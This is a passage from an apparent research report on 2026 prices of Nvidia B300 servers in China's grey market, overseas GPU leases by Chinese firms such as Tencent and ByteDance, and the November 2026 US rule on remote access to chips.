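| 10 October 2026 | over 17 | $2.54 million | 4.6 | 财经杂志 |

The multiples use US prices from two of the Reuters sources, about $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 from April. Asking prices were still rising in November and reached $2.8 million by the 9th, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

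In late 2025, buyers in China could evidently get the newest Nvidia server, months after its release, for about what an American company paid. If the Chinese price of 4 million yuan included value-added tax, the price before tax was almost exactly the American price of $500,000. By October the asking price in China had more than quadrupled.

Pan and colleagues attribute the first doubling to a crackdown on smuggling and strong demand from Chinese technology companies. The crackdown included the US prosecution in March of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. Their sources also mentioned delayed H200 deliveries, which left buyers with fewer alternatives.

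Quotes could differ by a fifth even within one week. On 4 August, a day after the 12-million-yuan report, 钛媒体 put a B300 server in its top configuration at 14.5 million yuan. Some of that difference may come from ordinary memory and storage, which had become expensive and which vary between eight-GPU servers. Most quotes omit these amounts.

Orders for later delivery were much cheaper. A market executive at a chip services company told 财经杂志 that in early August a B300 server arriving in Shenzhen in 8 to 12 weeks cost $1.35 million, or about 9.06 million yuan. On 8 September, the price was 10.3 million yuan including tax for delivery in four to eight weeks, according to a purchase contract the executive showed the magazine. The August price was about a quarter below that for immediate delivery, and the September price was about a third below.

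The contract price is the best documented in the series because the buyer and seller had put their terms in writing. It was 9.1 million yuan ($1.36 million) before tax, two and a half times the American price. The usual headline figure in September was more than four times the American price.

A rumoured bulk order also suggests that big buyers paid less than the headline price. 雷峰网 reports that one large company in eastern China was trying to buy B300 servers, possibly more than 10,000 of them. At 12 million yuan each, 10,000 servers would cost 120 billion yuan, almost half of what CAICT expected the Chinese rental market to earn that year. Either the order was much smaller than rumoured or the price was much lower.

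### Which American price?

Estimates of the American price of a B300 server range from about $400,000 to perhaps $680,000. The Financial Times described the low figure as the typical retail price of a DGX B300, the version that Nvidia sells under its own name. Reuters' sources gave $550,000 in April, and 财经杂志 used the same number in October. The high figure is inferred from *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026), which reports a late-November asking price of up to $3.4 million and puts it at five to six times the American price, implying an American price of $570,000 to $680,000.

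| American price | Multiple in June (8 million yuan) | Multiple on 10 October (17 million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| $550,000 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| $680,000 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

The price gap between China and America depends on which prices are compared and whether tax is included. The highest Chinese price, quoted in October, is six times the lowest American price, but without tax it is 3.3 times the highest American price.

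Of the three figures, $550,000 is the best supported for the spring. It was probably too low by October, because memory had become more expensive and rents abroad had risen. The venture capital firm a16z found that between January and October rents rose 111% for the B200 and 143% for the H200, according to 快科技's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026). Sellers of American servers probably raised their prices in response. Comparing an October price in Shenzhen with an April price in the United States therefore somewhat exaggerates the gap.

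### What rent would pay for the server?

A purchase price implies a minimum rent:

hardware cost per GPU-hour = server price ÷ (8 GPUs × 8,760 hours × years of use × share of time in use)

An eight-GPU server at 80% use provides 280,320 GPU-hours over five years. To cover the hardware cost, the owner has to earn $1.96 per GPU-hour on a $550,000 server and $9.05 on a 17-million-yuan server. Both figures exclude electricity, space, staff and interest, and assume the server is worth nothing after five years.

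The American result is realistic. In July, SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · 每美元性能* put a cloud company's full cost of owning a B300 at $2.26 per GPU-hour, which leaves about 30 cents for costs other than hardware.

Five years is a reasonable server life for the Chinese case too. In June the electronics supplier Hec Technology announced a five-year computing lease worth up to 12 billion yuan, according to Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Pens Second Big AI Computing Services Deal* (2026). A100 servers were also still selling more than five years after the chip's release. But the result depends heavily on this assumption. The 17-million-yuan server needs $15.09 per GPU-hour if it is used for three years instead of five, and $5.44 if it is used for seven years at 95% use.

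In yuan per month, the calculation looks like this for each B300 price, again with five years at 80%:

| Price paid for the server | Rent needed to cover the hardware (yuan per month) | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million yuan, late 2025 | 83,000 | 2.01 |
| 7 million yuan, April | 146,000 | 3.66 |
| 10.3 million yuan, September contract | 215,000 | 5.48 |
| 12 million yuan, early August | 250,000 | 6.39 |
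| 17 million yuan, October | 354,000 | 9.05 |

In April, buying a server to rent out still made sense, although the payback period was slightly longer than the two and a half to three years that the Melbourne lessor told 虎嗅网 was the industry's limit. A server bought for 7 million yuan and rented out for 190,000 yuan a month would pay for itself in 37 months. At a price of 17 million yuan and the same rent, it would take seven and a half years.

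B300 rents had presumably risen by October, but no published quote shows by how much. The H200's rent allows a rough estimate. A B300 has 1.7 times the H200's memory bandwidth, twice its memory and 2.3 times its 16-bit arithmetic speed. If customers paid in proportion to one of these, the August H200 rent of 140,000 yuan would put a B300 server between 233,000 and 319,000 yuan a month. The 250,000 needed at August's price is within that range, but the 354,000 needed in October is above it.

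An owner who bought an H200 server for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 would recover that price in under 18 months at the August 2026 rent. A former investment banker who built a data centre in Guizhou with friends in 2025 told 财经杂志 that it was filled with Nvidia servers and fully let to one large internet company. The banker's only regret was not buying more servers while they were cheap.

Newer buyers were under more pressure. A company that rents computing power to Chinese researchers told 虎嗅网 that its profit margin on GPUs was only 5% to 10%, because hardware prices had risen faster than the rent customers would accept.

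### Why rents and purchase prices came apart

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally rent a B300 in another country, which probably kept lessors in China from charging much more than lessors abroad. *B300 Rental Cost in 2026*, a guide by the computing marketplace Akash, gives a median advertised price abroad of $8.31 per GPU-hour in August (Narahari, 2026). That equals about 325,000 yuan a month for a server. Foreign competition did not limit the purchase price in the same way, because a customer who needed a B300 inside China could not substitute one in Malaysia.

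Some customers needed controlled GPUs inside China, for instance because they could not send their data abroad. Their willingness to pay might set the price of the few servers available but have little effect on the much larger rental market.

Buyers may also have been counting on resale. Someone who bought a server for 12 million yuan in early August and sold it for 17 million in October made 5 million yuan, more than two years of rent at April's best rate. While prices keep rising, rent hardly matters to such a buyer, so the five-year calculation is a poor guide to what they will pay. But it gives some idea of how far the price could fall if the resale buyers left.

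Pan and colleagues found that many Chinese technology companies avoided owning restricted Nvidia hardware for fear of US sanctions, and that some turned to renting when purchase prices rose too far. Both should have pushed rents up relative to purchase prices, so neither explains why the opposite happened.

The last possibility is that few people paid 17 million yuan. No rental business could justify that price, so it is more plausible as dealers' asking price than as what customers regularly paid.

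### How reliable are the quotes?

Much of the stock on offer did not exist. 雷峰网 learned of at least three or four deals in which the supposed seller had no servers but asked for proof of funds and company documents before showing anything. The source believed the real aim was to collect information on the finances and computing plans of important Chinese companies.

财经杂志 followed one broker who went to Shenzhen in August after hearing that the city had 1,000 B300 servers in stock. The broker was told that an owner was staying at a hotel there, and found 40 or 50 other brokers waiting outside. After two months, the broker had seen one genuine offer, for a single server that the owner would sell only to a buyer who also ordered about eight more for later delivery. That server therefore effectively cost more than its quoted price, by whatever the buyer stood to lose on the other eight.

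Buyers were unreliable too. One sent the broker fake bank records, and another, supposedly from a local fire safety association, stopped replying when asked for proof of funds. Dozens of brokers can also pass on the same customer's enquiry or advertise the same server, which would make the market seem larger and more active than it is.

Some sales involved real servers. Another broker counted at least four B300s, eight H100s and more than ten H200s in three warehouses in September. That broker's deal for four AMD servers nearly collapsed because the buyer and seller disagreed over who should pay three percentage points of tax. In an earlier purchase of memory chips, a middleman disappeared with more than 8 million yuan.

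Broken contracts have a more direct effect on the B300 price. The September contract set a penalty of 5% for late delivery and 30% for selling the server to someone else. On a price of 10.3 million yuan, the 30% penalty is 3.1 million. A seller who refunded the buyer, paid the penalty and sold the server at the going price of 15 million would still be about 1.6 million yuan better off, less some interest. The buyer could not count on a court to enforce the penalty, because the server had entered China in breach of US controls and possibly of Chinese customs law.

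The broker in Shenzhen said the B300s available for immediate delivery had come onto the market through this kind of default. If so, later delivery was discounted largely because the server might never arrive, and each default sent a buyer back to bid for the few machines in stock.

A grey-market server is also worth less than the same machine in Virginia, because the owner bears the whole cost of a failed GPU. Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for such systems. The ratio of the two prices omits this cost, so it understates what Chinese buyers pay for a working machine.

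The upward trend in prices is much more certain than the prices themselves. Over ten months, four newsrooms heard steadily higher prices from different people, and one supplier said the contract price for later delivery rose 14% in about five weeks. But every figure above 10.3 million yuan is an asking price that dealers quoted to reporters, and dealers benefit when buyers expect prices to keep rising.

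## How do Chinese companies rent controlled GPUs in other countries, and what do they pay?

A Chinese company that could not get a B300 at home, or did not want to pay a Shenzhen dealer's price for one, could rent the chip in another country, which was generally lawful until November 2026. The best-documented tenant, reportedly Tencent, agreed in 2025 to leases that work out at $3.09 per GPU-hour for B200s in Osaka and $3.39 for B300s in Sydney, excluding a set-up fee. Both look like ordinary prices for large leases of several years. Tenants also faced late deliveries, Chinese limits on exporting data, and the risk that a change in US rules would end the lease.

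### Why renting was lawful

US export rules cover the movement of goods, software and technology. When a developer in Shanghai runs a program on a chip in Osaka, the chip stays in Japan and the results are sent to China. In January 2009, BIS concluded that selling computing capacity is outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, as quoted by the software industry group BSA (2023). BIS (2014) returned to that opinion when someone asked about software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it. By January 2026, cloud companies had organised their compliance around this reading for nearly twenty years, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

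In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that the licence requirement for buyers with a Chinese parent company also covered foreign subsidiaries, according to Quartz (2026). So a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to buy a B200, but could rent one from a Malaysian owner without a licence.

Chinese companies could do more than rent GPUs in the United States, because a domestic sale is not an export. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) note in *No Red Flags* that these companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad.

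The Biden administration tried to limit this access with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and capped the number of chips the middle tier could buy, according to SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which had never been enforced. Data-centre operators in Singapore told the Financial Times that Chinese demand had grown since April, when Washington restricted the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*.

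Renting was unlawful for some purposes. In its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer's model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning covered companies that sold chips to a cloud provider and Americans who supported the training. BIS added that it might blacklist foreign companies that trained such models, even if they had broken no rule. These warnings did not apply to ordinary commercial chatbots.

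In August 2026 the enforcement arm of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was listing the countries where Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely, although the practice was still legal. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* reports doubts that BIS had the power to regulate cloud computing. The think tank IAPS makes a similar point in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, since the licence requirements apply to physical chips. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January to give BIS that power, but the Senate had not passed the bill when BIS issued a rule on 19 November requiring licences for data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing.

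### How an overseas lease works

Typically, a non-Chinese company buys and houses the servers, and a Chinese customer commits to renting them for several years. The company often finds the customer before it buys the servers. On 4 July 2025, the Japanese company Datasection (2025) announced that it had obtained 625 servers with 5,000 B200s for a new site in Osaka, at the request of a potential client it described as one of the world's largest cloud providers. Six days later, Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) disclosed that the contract was worth $135.3 million a year for three years.

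The Financial Times identified Datasection's client as Tencent, according to Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell AI chips*, though Datasection's filings do not name it. *Tencent uses Datasection's Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025), a longer account reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, puts the cost of the Osaka chips at $272 million. The rent would cover that in two years and total $406 million over the full three years, about one and a half times the cost of the chips. The difference has to cover electricity, the building and staff.

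The lease also made the purchase easier to finance. Datasection sold marketing services before it moved into AI infrastructure, and few banks would lend such a company enough to buy 5,000 B200s without a signed contract from a very large customer. Datasection was also raising 50 billion yen (about $320 million) from a Singapore-based investor.

Datasection still takes some risk on the value of the hardware, because its chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, spreads the cost of the chips over five years, while the tenant has committed to only three. The contract lets Datasection, but not the tenant, extend the lease by two years. If market rents fall below $3.09, Datasection can hold the tenant to the old price for those two years, and if they rise, it can let the lease expire and charge someone else more. A tenant would normally expect a lower rent for granting this option, so the Osaka lease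 was somewhat more expensive than its annual fee suggests.

### The documented rentals

Tencent's second lease, for a cluster in Sydney, was larger. Datasection agreed in October 2025 to supply the cluster for about $266 million a year, then switched the planned chips from B200s to B300s. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025), dated 19 December, gives the revised price as $297 million a year for three years, plus a one-off set-up fee of $74 million. Press reports put Tencent's contracts with Datasection at more than $1.2 billion, which matches the Osaka lease plus the original Sydney one. The revision raises the total to $1.37 billion. Two-thirds of the 15,000 chips were for Sydney, although some reports place them all in Japan.

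While Osaka was running late, the same customer placed a third order, for capacity that Datasection bought from an unnamed partner. The customer paid $25.8 million for October 2025, more than twice the monthly rent for Osaka, according to a filing by Datasection that December. The order ran for six months from mid-September and renewed automatically.

Tencent said its use of cloud services was transparent and legal. Ishihara said Datasection had obtained approvals from the US Commerce Department and Nvidia.

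In Indonesia, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that works on AI for finance and drug discovery, rented 2,304 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison had bought them for about $100 million, in 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system with 72 chips each. The racks arrived in Jakarta in October 2025, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal investigation. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US controls.

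ByteDance's plans in Malaysia were more than fifteen times as large. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian provider, to install about 36,000 B200s in some 500 systems. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, according to Reuters. Aolani was then operating about $100 million of hardware, a spokesman said (The Standard, *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*), so about 96% of the planned hardware, by cost, was not yet in place. The Decoder reported that ByteDance was also discussing capacity in Indonesia.

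By November the Journal described ByteDance as the main tenant of roughly $2.5 billion of Aolani hardware, which suggests that much of the plan had gone ahead. *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (2026), by the investor Michael Parekh, summarises that article and reports that ByteDance also accounted for nearly 70% of the business of DayOne, a data-centre operator, and that Alibaba planned to use Nvidia servers at a site in Senawang, Malaysia. According to The Next Web, Alibaba already used Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that the US government was investigating for possible diversion of chips.

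Chinese customers also rented from American companies. The Information found that Google and Microsoft were offering Nvidia servers outside China to Chinese companies, including start-ups. It also reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States. Introl reports that Shenzhen University, a much smaller customer, spent about 200,000 yuan ($28,000) on Amazon servers with A100s and H100s. That amount would rent one H100 server for twelve days at Amazon's list price before its June 2025 cut.

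There is less evidence from the Gulf. Datasection signed a memorandum with a company in the United Arab Emirates in February 2026, according to Japan IR, but the two agreed only to explore a project, and the memorandum named no Chinese tenant. In January 2026 Chinese developers were in talks to rent systems with Rubin chips, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell, in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*, which gives no prices or quantities. Such leases were harder to arrange in the Gulf because landlords there had needed a US licence for the chips since 2023, which let the US government ask about their tenants. Landlords in Japan, Australia and Malaysia needed no licence.

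### What Chinese tenants paid

Dividing Osaka's annual fee by the GPU-hours in a year gives $135,342,000 ÷ (5,000 × 8,760), or $3.09 per GPU-hour. This assumes that the contract covers every GPU at the site, which the filing does not state. If Datasection kept a tenth of them as spares, the price would be $3.43. The GPU count behind the Sydney price, 10,000 B300s in 1,250 servers, comes from a Datasection press release.

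| Tenant and landlord | Place | Chips | Published terms | Implied dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent (reported), Datasection | Osaka | 5,000 B200 | $135.3 million a year for 3 years, July 2025 | 3.09 |
| Tencent (reported), Datasection | Sydney | 10,000 B300 | $297 million a year for 3 years, plus $74 million, December 2025 | 3.39, or 3.67 with the fee |
| Tencent (reported), Datasection's partner | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | $25.8 million for October 2025 | – |
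| INF Tech, Indosat | Jakarta | 2,304 Blackwell | Hardware about $100 million | – |
| ByteDance, Aolani | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200 | Hardware over $2.5 billion | – |
| Unnamed AI company, Sharon AI | Australia | 2,048 B300 | $373 million over 5 years, August 2026 | 4.16 |

The Osaka price looks normal for its date. Few B200 contracts can be dated to mid-2025, but one-year H100 contracts cost $1.80 to $2.10 per GPU-hour in the second quarter, according to SemiAnalysis' survey. That is $1.82 to $2.12 per petaflop-hour, while Tencent paid $1.37 on a B200. The comparison makes a large surcharge for Chinese customers unlikely, but it does not prove that Tencent got a bargain, because newer chips usually cost less per unit of computation and three-year tenants expect a discount.

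The Sydney revision is a useful check because the tenant, landlord and site stayed the same while the chip changed. If the number of GPUs also stayed the same, replacing B200s with B300s raised the rent by about 11%. Nebius, which sells to the general market, charged 10% more for a B300 than for a B200 before its October 2026 price rise.

The last row of the table is a contract with another Australian landlord, Sharon AI. *Sharon AI signs USD $373 million cloud deal in Australia* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company signed the five-year contract in August 2026. BTW Media gives the initial deployment as 2,048 B300s, which works out to $4.16 per GPU-hour, 13% more than Tencent's Sydney price including the set-up fee. Rents rose steeply in the eight months between the two contracts, though less for long contracts than on the spot market, so the dates alone would explain about this much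 difference. Sharon AI describes its customer only as a global AI platform, so it could also be Chinese.

Older chips followed a similar pattern. The Melbourne lessor's top H200 price for Chinese customers in August 2026 works out at $2.68 per GPU-hour, compared with $4.50 at Nebius for customers with no commitment.

Competition probably kept these prices near the going rate. An operator that asked a Chinese customer for much more would have lost the customer to a competitor, since operators in at least half a dozen countries could legally make the same offer. Operators did not need to give discounts either. Ishihara said that demand was strong enough for them to replace a lost customer easily.

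The two most reliable prices both come from Datasection's rentals to Tencent. They are what Datasection receives, which may be less than Tencent pays, because Datasection sells through a Tokyo company, NowNaw, whose margin is not public.

We can't calculate the rent for the other deals. The filing on Tencent's interim order gives the payment, $25.8 million, but not the number of GPUs. That payment would cover about 11,000 B200s for October at the Osaka price, but the chips may have been older and cheaper. For INF Tech and ByteDance, only the hardware cost is public. Spread over five years of constant use, it comes to $0.99 per GPU-hour for INF Tech in Jakarta and $1.59 for ByteDance in Malaysia. These figures are a lower bound on the long-term rent, and the chips' owners would charge much more. The Malaysian figure is 60% higher for chips of the same generation, so at least one of the press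 estimates is probably rough or includes extra equipment. No contract values are public for the Google, Microsoft and Oracle rentals.

Renting abroad was cheaper than renting in China. In April 2026, a B300 server in China cost up to $4.76 per GPU-hour on a one-year contract. Tencent's Sydney price, including the fee, was 23% lower, partly because Tencent committed for longer and partly because rents rose in the four months between the two prices.

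### Delays, data and the risk of losing the chips

Distance is the least serious practical problem, since delay hardly affects training. A signal takes at least 14 milliseconds to travel from Shanghai to Osaka and back, and about 80 to Sydney and back. This delay matters mainly when people in China use a finished model running on a foreign chip. Chinese companies can avoid that problem by using foreign chips to serve foreign customers, as ByteDance planned to do in Malaysia.

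Text training data can be sent over a network quickly, but video takes much longer. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, at four bytes per token, is around 60 terabytes and takes about 13 hours to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. A finished model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes 13 minutes. Ten petabytes of video would take three months, so a company training a video generator needs a much faster connection or has to collect the video outside China.

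Chinese law restricts what data companies can send abroad. Under rules that China's internet regulator issued in March 2024, a company can export personal data on more than a million people if it passes a government security assessment, and smaller transfers face lighter requirements. An assessment takes time and may fail, so a company that wants to use years of customer records would often find it simpler to rent chips inside China. Tom's Hardware slightly overstates the restriction when it reports that private data must stay in China and that companies that train a base model abroad therefore have to do any further training on Chinese users' data at home.

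Because of these limits, Chinese companies usually train models abroad and run them in China. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models at least partly in Southeast Asia, according to the Financial Times, and could then bring the finished models home to run on Chinese chips. DeepSeek, which had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the controls, was an exception and kept training in China.

A tenant also depends on the landlord to deliver on time. The Osaka site was due to start in September 2025 but slipped to December, partly because the customer asked for more capacity. The Sydney site was due in late March 2026, but in April Datasection said that late materials and equipment had delayed it, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. In the meantime, a company may rent another provider's machines for more per month than the late ones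 would have cost, as Tencent did with its interim order.

Tenants in a shared cloud also face queues, small allocations and little freedom to customise the systems, according to Tom's Hardware. Insiders told the Wall Street Journal that earlier Blackwell rentals had been expensive and awkward to operate. A large tenant can pay to avoid most of these problems. Tencent's $74 million fee in Sydney was for a reserved cluster with its own network and security design. Spread over three years, the fee adds 28 cents, or 8%, to the price of each GPU-hour.

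A tenant could also lose the fee because, according to MEXC's account, Datasection may cancel the contracts if US rules tighten. If it had done so after one year in Sydney, without a refund, the fee would have added 84 cents per GPU-hour instead of 28, for a total of $4.24. The tenant would also have had to find another 10,000 B300s in a largely sold-out market. Ishihara thought the site might, at worst, stop for a week while Datasection found a new customer, so most of the loss would fall on the tenant.

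By late 2026, Nvidia had asked its cloud partners outside China to keep Chinese customers below a ceiling that varied between 30% and 49%, Parekh reports. The November rule gave companies already renting out GPUs 90 days to obtain a licence. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some companies with Chinese customers were reportedly trying to sell their chips, according to Nanos and colleagues.

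### Nvidia's defence and the critics' reply

Nvidia said these rentals complied with US export rules. It told Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance*, that the rules allowed clouds outside the controlled countries "by design". It argued that winning those clouds' business would bring tens of billions of dollars and well-paid jobs to the United States. It also argued that export controls had already given the Chinese market to foreign competitors, who could take the rest of Asia next. Nvidia added that its finance, compliance and field teams vetted every cloud partner.

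Nvidia was right about the law. Officials had known about remote access for years, and they never enforced the one rule that would have limited the number of chips in most of these countries. Vetting is a weaker answer to the critics, because they objected to customers using the chips exactly as their rental contracts allowed. It does help against smuggling, since it can show that the company renting out the chips is real and will keep them where it says.

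Michael Lawler, the Republican who sponsored the House bill, called remote access a real tool for the Chinese Communist Party to avoid the controls. Critics argue that the controls exist to limit what Chinese developers can train, and that training a model on chips in Malaysia instead of China makes little difference to the result. The Institute for Security and Technology acknowledged that restricting remote access would hurt American companies' competitiveness.

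Much of the disagreement depends on what Chinese tenants would do without Nvidia's chips. In 2025 and most of 2026, renting Huawei machines abroad was not a realistic alternative for training at this scale. Huawei was short of chips even for customers in China, and began renting its newest ones to customers abroad only at the end of November 2026. If tenants could rent equally good Huawei machines abroad, closing the route would move revenue from Nvidia to Huawei and leave Chinese developers with as much computing as before. Nvidia's warning about losing Asia therefore becomes more plausible as Huawei's production grows.

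The US government has some reason to prefer rentals to smuggling if it can find out who the renters are, because a chip rented in Japan can be switched off, unlike one smuggled into Shenzhen. CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* advised against using the existing controls to restrict Chinese customers' access to cloud computing, because this did not appear feasible and might have adverse consequences.

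## What did the November 2026 US rules on remote access change, and how did prices respond?

On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. B300 rental prices rose by almost 10% in China from mid-November to early December, and fell by 7% to 10% outside China during November. The rule could explain both changes if it left foreign data centres with empty capacity and Chinese customers competing for the chips in China. But Nvidia had begun restricting its partners' Chinese business before the rule, a lot of new capacity was on its way, and the price records cover only a few weeks, so it is unclear how much the rule affected prices.

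### From the AI Diffusion Rule to Nvidia's 51% requirement

The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited these rentals indirectly. Besides capping chip exports, it created a control on the weights (learned parameters) of certain advanced AI models, according to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. BIS formally removed the rule 18 months after announcing its end, and in the meantime companies could not be sure which parts still applied, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the November rule.

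The licence requirement for chips going to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent still applied. BIS introduced it in November 2023, and the AI Diffusion Rule only moved it to another section of the regulations, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains. When BIS (2026) confirmed the requirement on 31 May, it also told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using chips they already had until further notice, even if the chips had arrived without a required licence.

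Congress was considering a more direct approach. The Remote Access Security Act would have amended the main export control law to let BIS regulate the remote use of chips as well as their shipment. The House had passed it in January, but the Senate had not by the time BIS acted. Over the summer, BIS's enforcement staff were still working out which countries Chinese companies were renting chips in.

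Nvidia acted first. In early November the press reported that it wanted at least 51% of its overseas cloud partners' new business to come from customers outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes this as a share of revenue, while Downing calls it a quota. The 51% minimum matches the upper end of the 30% to 49% ceilings on Chinese customers that Parekh reported. A cloud partner adding $100 million of Chinese business would have needed about $104 million of new business from other customers. The partners had good reason to comply because they depended on Nvidia for their next chips.

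### What the rule requires

BIS announced the rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later. It is an interim final rule, which means it takes effect before the public has a chance to comment. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the supply of chips rather than rental contracts. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies "a significant volume of computing power". Chinese companies include those with an ultimate parent in China, and the same requirement applies to Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by not asking who the tenants are.

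A company that rents out chips may also need a licence long after the chips arrive. US rules treat a change in how someone uses a chip within a foreign country as a transfer, which BIS can regulate much like an export. For example, if a data centre in Osaka bought chips for Japanese customers and later rented most of them to a Chinese company, the new rental would need a licence. Morrison Foerster says this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export. The owner also can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of American content.

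Landlords that already had large Chinese tenants got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, so some of these rentals may continue. Landlords that carry on without a licence "face future export restrictions".

The rules exempt recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which runs some of the largest recommendation systems in the world. It is also hard to police, because the same GPUs can recommend videos and train a language model on the same day.

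### How many chips are 12 million TPP?

A landlord needs a licence if the chips serving the Chinese companies have a combined score, or aggregate TPP, above 12 million. The maximum number of chips of one type that it can rent to them without a licence is 12 million divided by that chip's TPP.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips without a licence | Whole eight-GPU servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 | 300 |
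| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 758 | 94 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 41 |
| GB200 | about 40,000 | about 300 | – |
| B300 | 54,000–60,000 | 200–222 | 25–27 |

Four 72-chip racks of GB200s are just below the limit and five are above it. The reported Tencent cluster in Sydney, with 10,000 B300s, is 45 to 50 times the limit.

A Chinese start-up could still do useful work below the threshold. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would train a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in about 39 hours. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take eight months, which is too slow for a company trying to keep up with the leading developers.

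The limit is also stricter for the B300 than for other chips, because the 4-bit arithmetic behind its high TPP is less useful for training than for running models. A cluster at the limit can do about 750 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second if it uses H100s or B200s, but only 450 to 500 quadrillion if it uses B300s.

A tenant might try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s in each of ten places. The rule partly prevents this by counting "linked data centres" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one unit. Ten sites working together on one training run would probably count as linked. But sites that each ran their own copy of a finished model for different users might not need to share anything. The rule therefore seems better suited to stopping large training runs than the use of finished models.

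### Five countries, and an exception for American companies

Under the second part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. BIS sees a high risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted to China.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement. They do have to file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep installing B300s in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption does not cover the first part of the rule, so the American company would still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP of those chips to Chinese customers.

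Neither part of the rule seems to cover data centres in the United States, because installing a chip in Virginia is not an export and the rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers". If that reading is correct, a Chinese company that loses its cluster in Malaysia could legally rent one in Virginia, if an American provider was willing to rent to it.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". But according to Morrison Foerster, the rule also contains "significant but contestable" statements about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely.

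The uncertainty probably comes from the word "for" in the 2023 requirement, which covers chips shipped for a company headquartered in China. Many landlords signed a Chinese tenant before ordering the chips. A prosecutor could argue that these chips were for the tenant. The landlord could reply that it bought the chips, kept them on its own premises and could rent them to someone else after the lease ended.

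The landlord has the better argument. BIS had accepted since 2009 that providing computing power is not an export, and much of the new control would be unnecessary if the old requirement already covered chips that a landlord bought to serve a Chinese tenant. But an investigation or the refusal of its next licence could cost a landlord more than one tenant is worth, even if it never lost in court. The dispute therefore gives landlords a reason to drop Chinese customers without waiting to see whether BIS would grant a licence.

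### Authority and enforcement

BIS avoids most of the doubts about its power to regulate cloud computing by controlling chips instead of rentals, at least for future shipments. Its legal position is weaker for chips that landlords already own and that have not moved. The threat of "future export restrictions" suggests BIS expects to enforce the 90-day deadline mainly by cutting off a landlord's next delivery. That is a serious threat to a company that wants to expand, but much less so to one that plans to run its current machines until they wear out.

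In an unusual step, BIS also distanced itself from its own rule, describing it in the announcement as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS still has to process the licences and investigate violations, which requires knowing who a landlord's customers are and how much computing they use.

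Suppliers and landlords have to do much of that checking themselves, including looking for Chinese owners behind a foreign company. This can be difficult for a landlord that sells through an intermediary, as Datasection does. The rule covers indirect access, so using an intermediary does not make a banned rental legal, but it may make the rental harder to detect.

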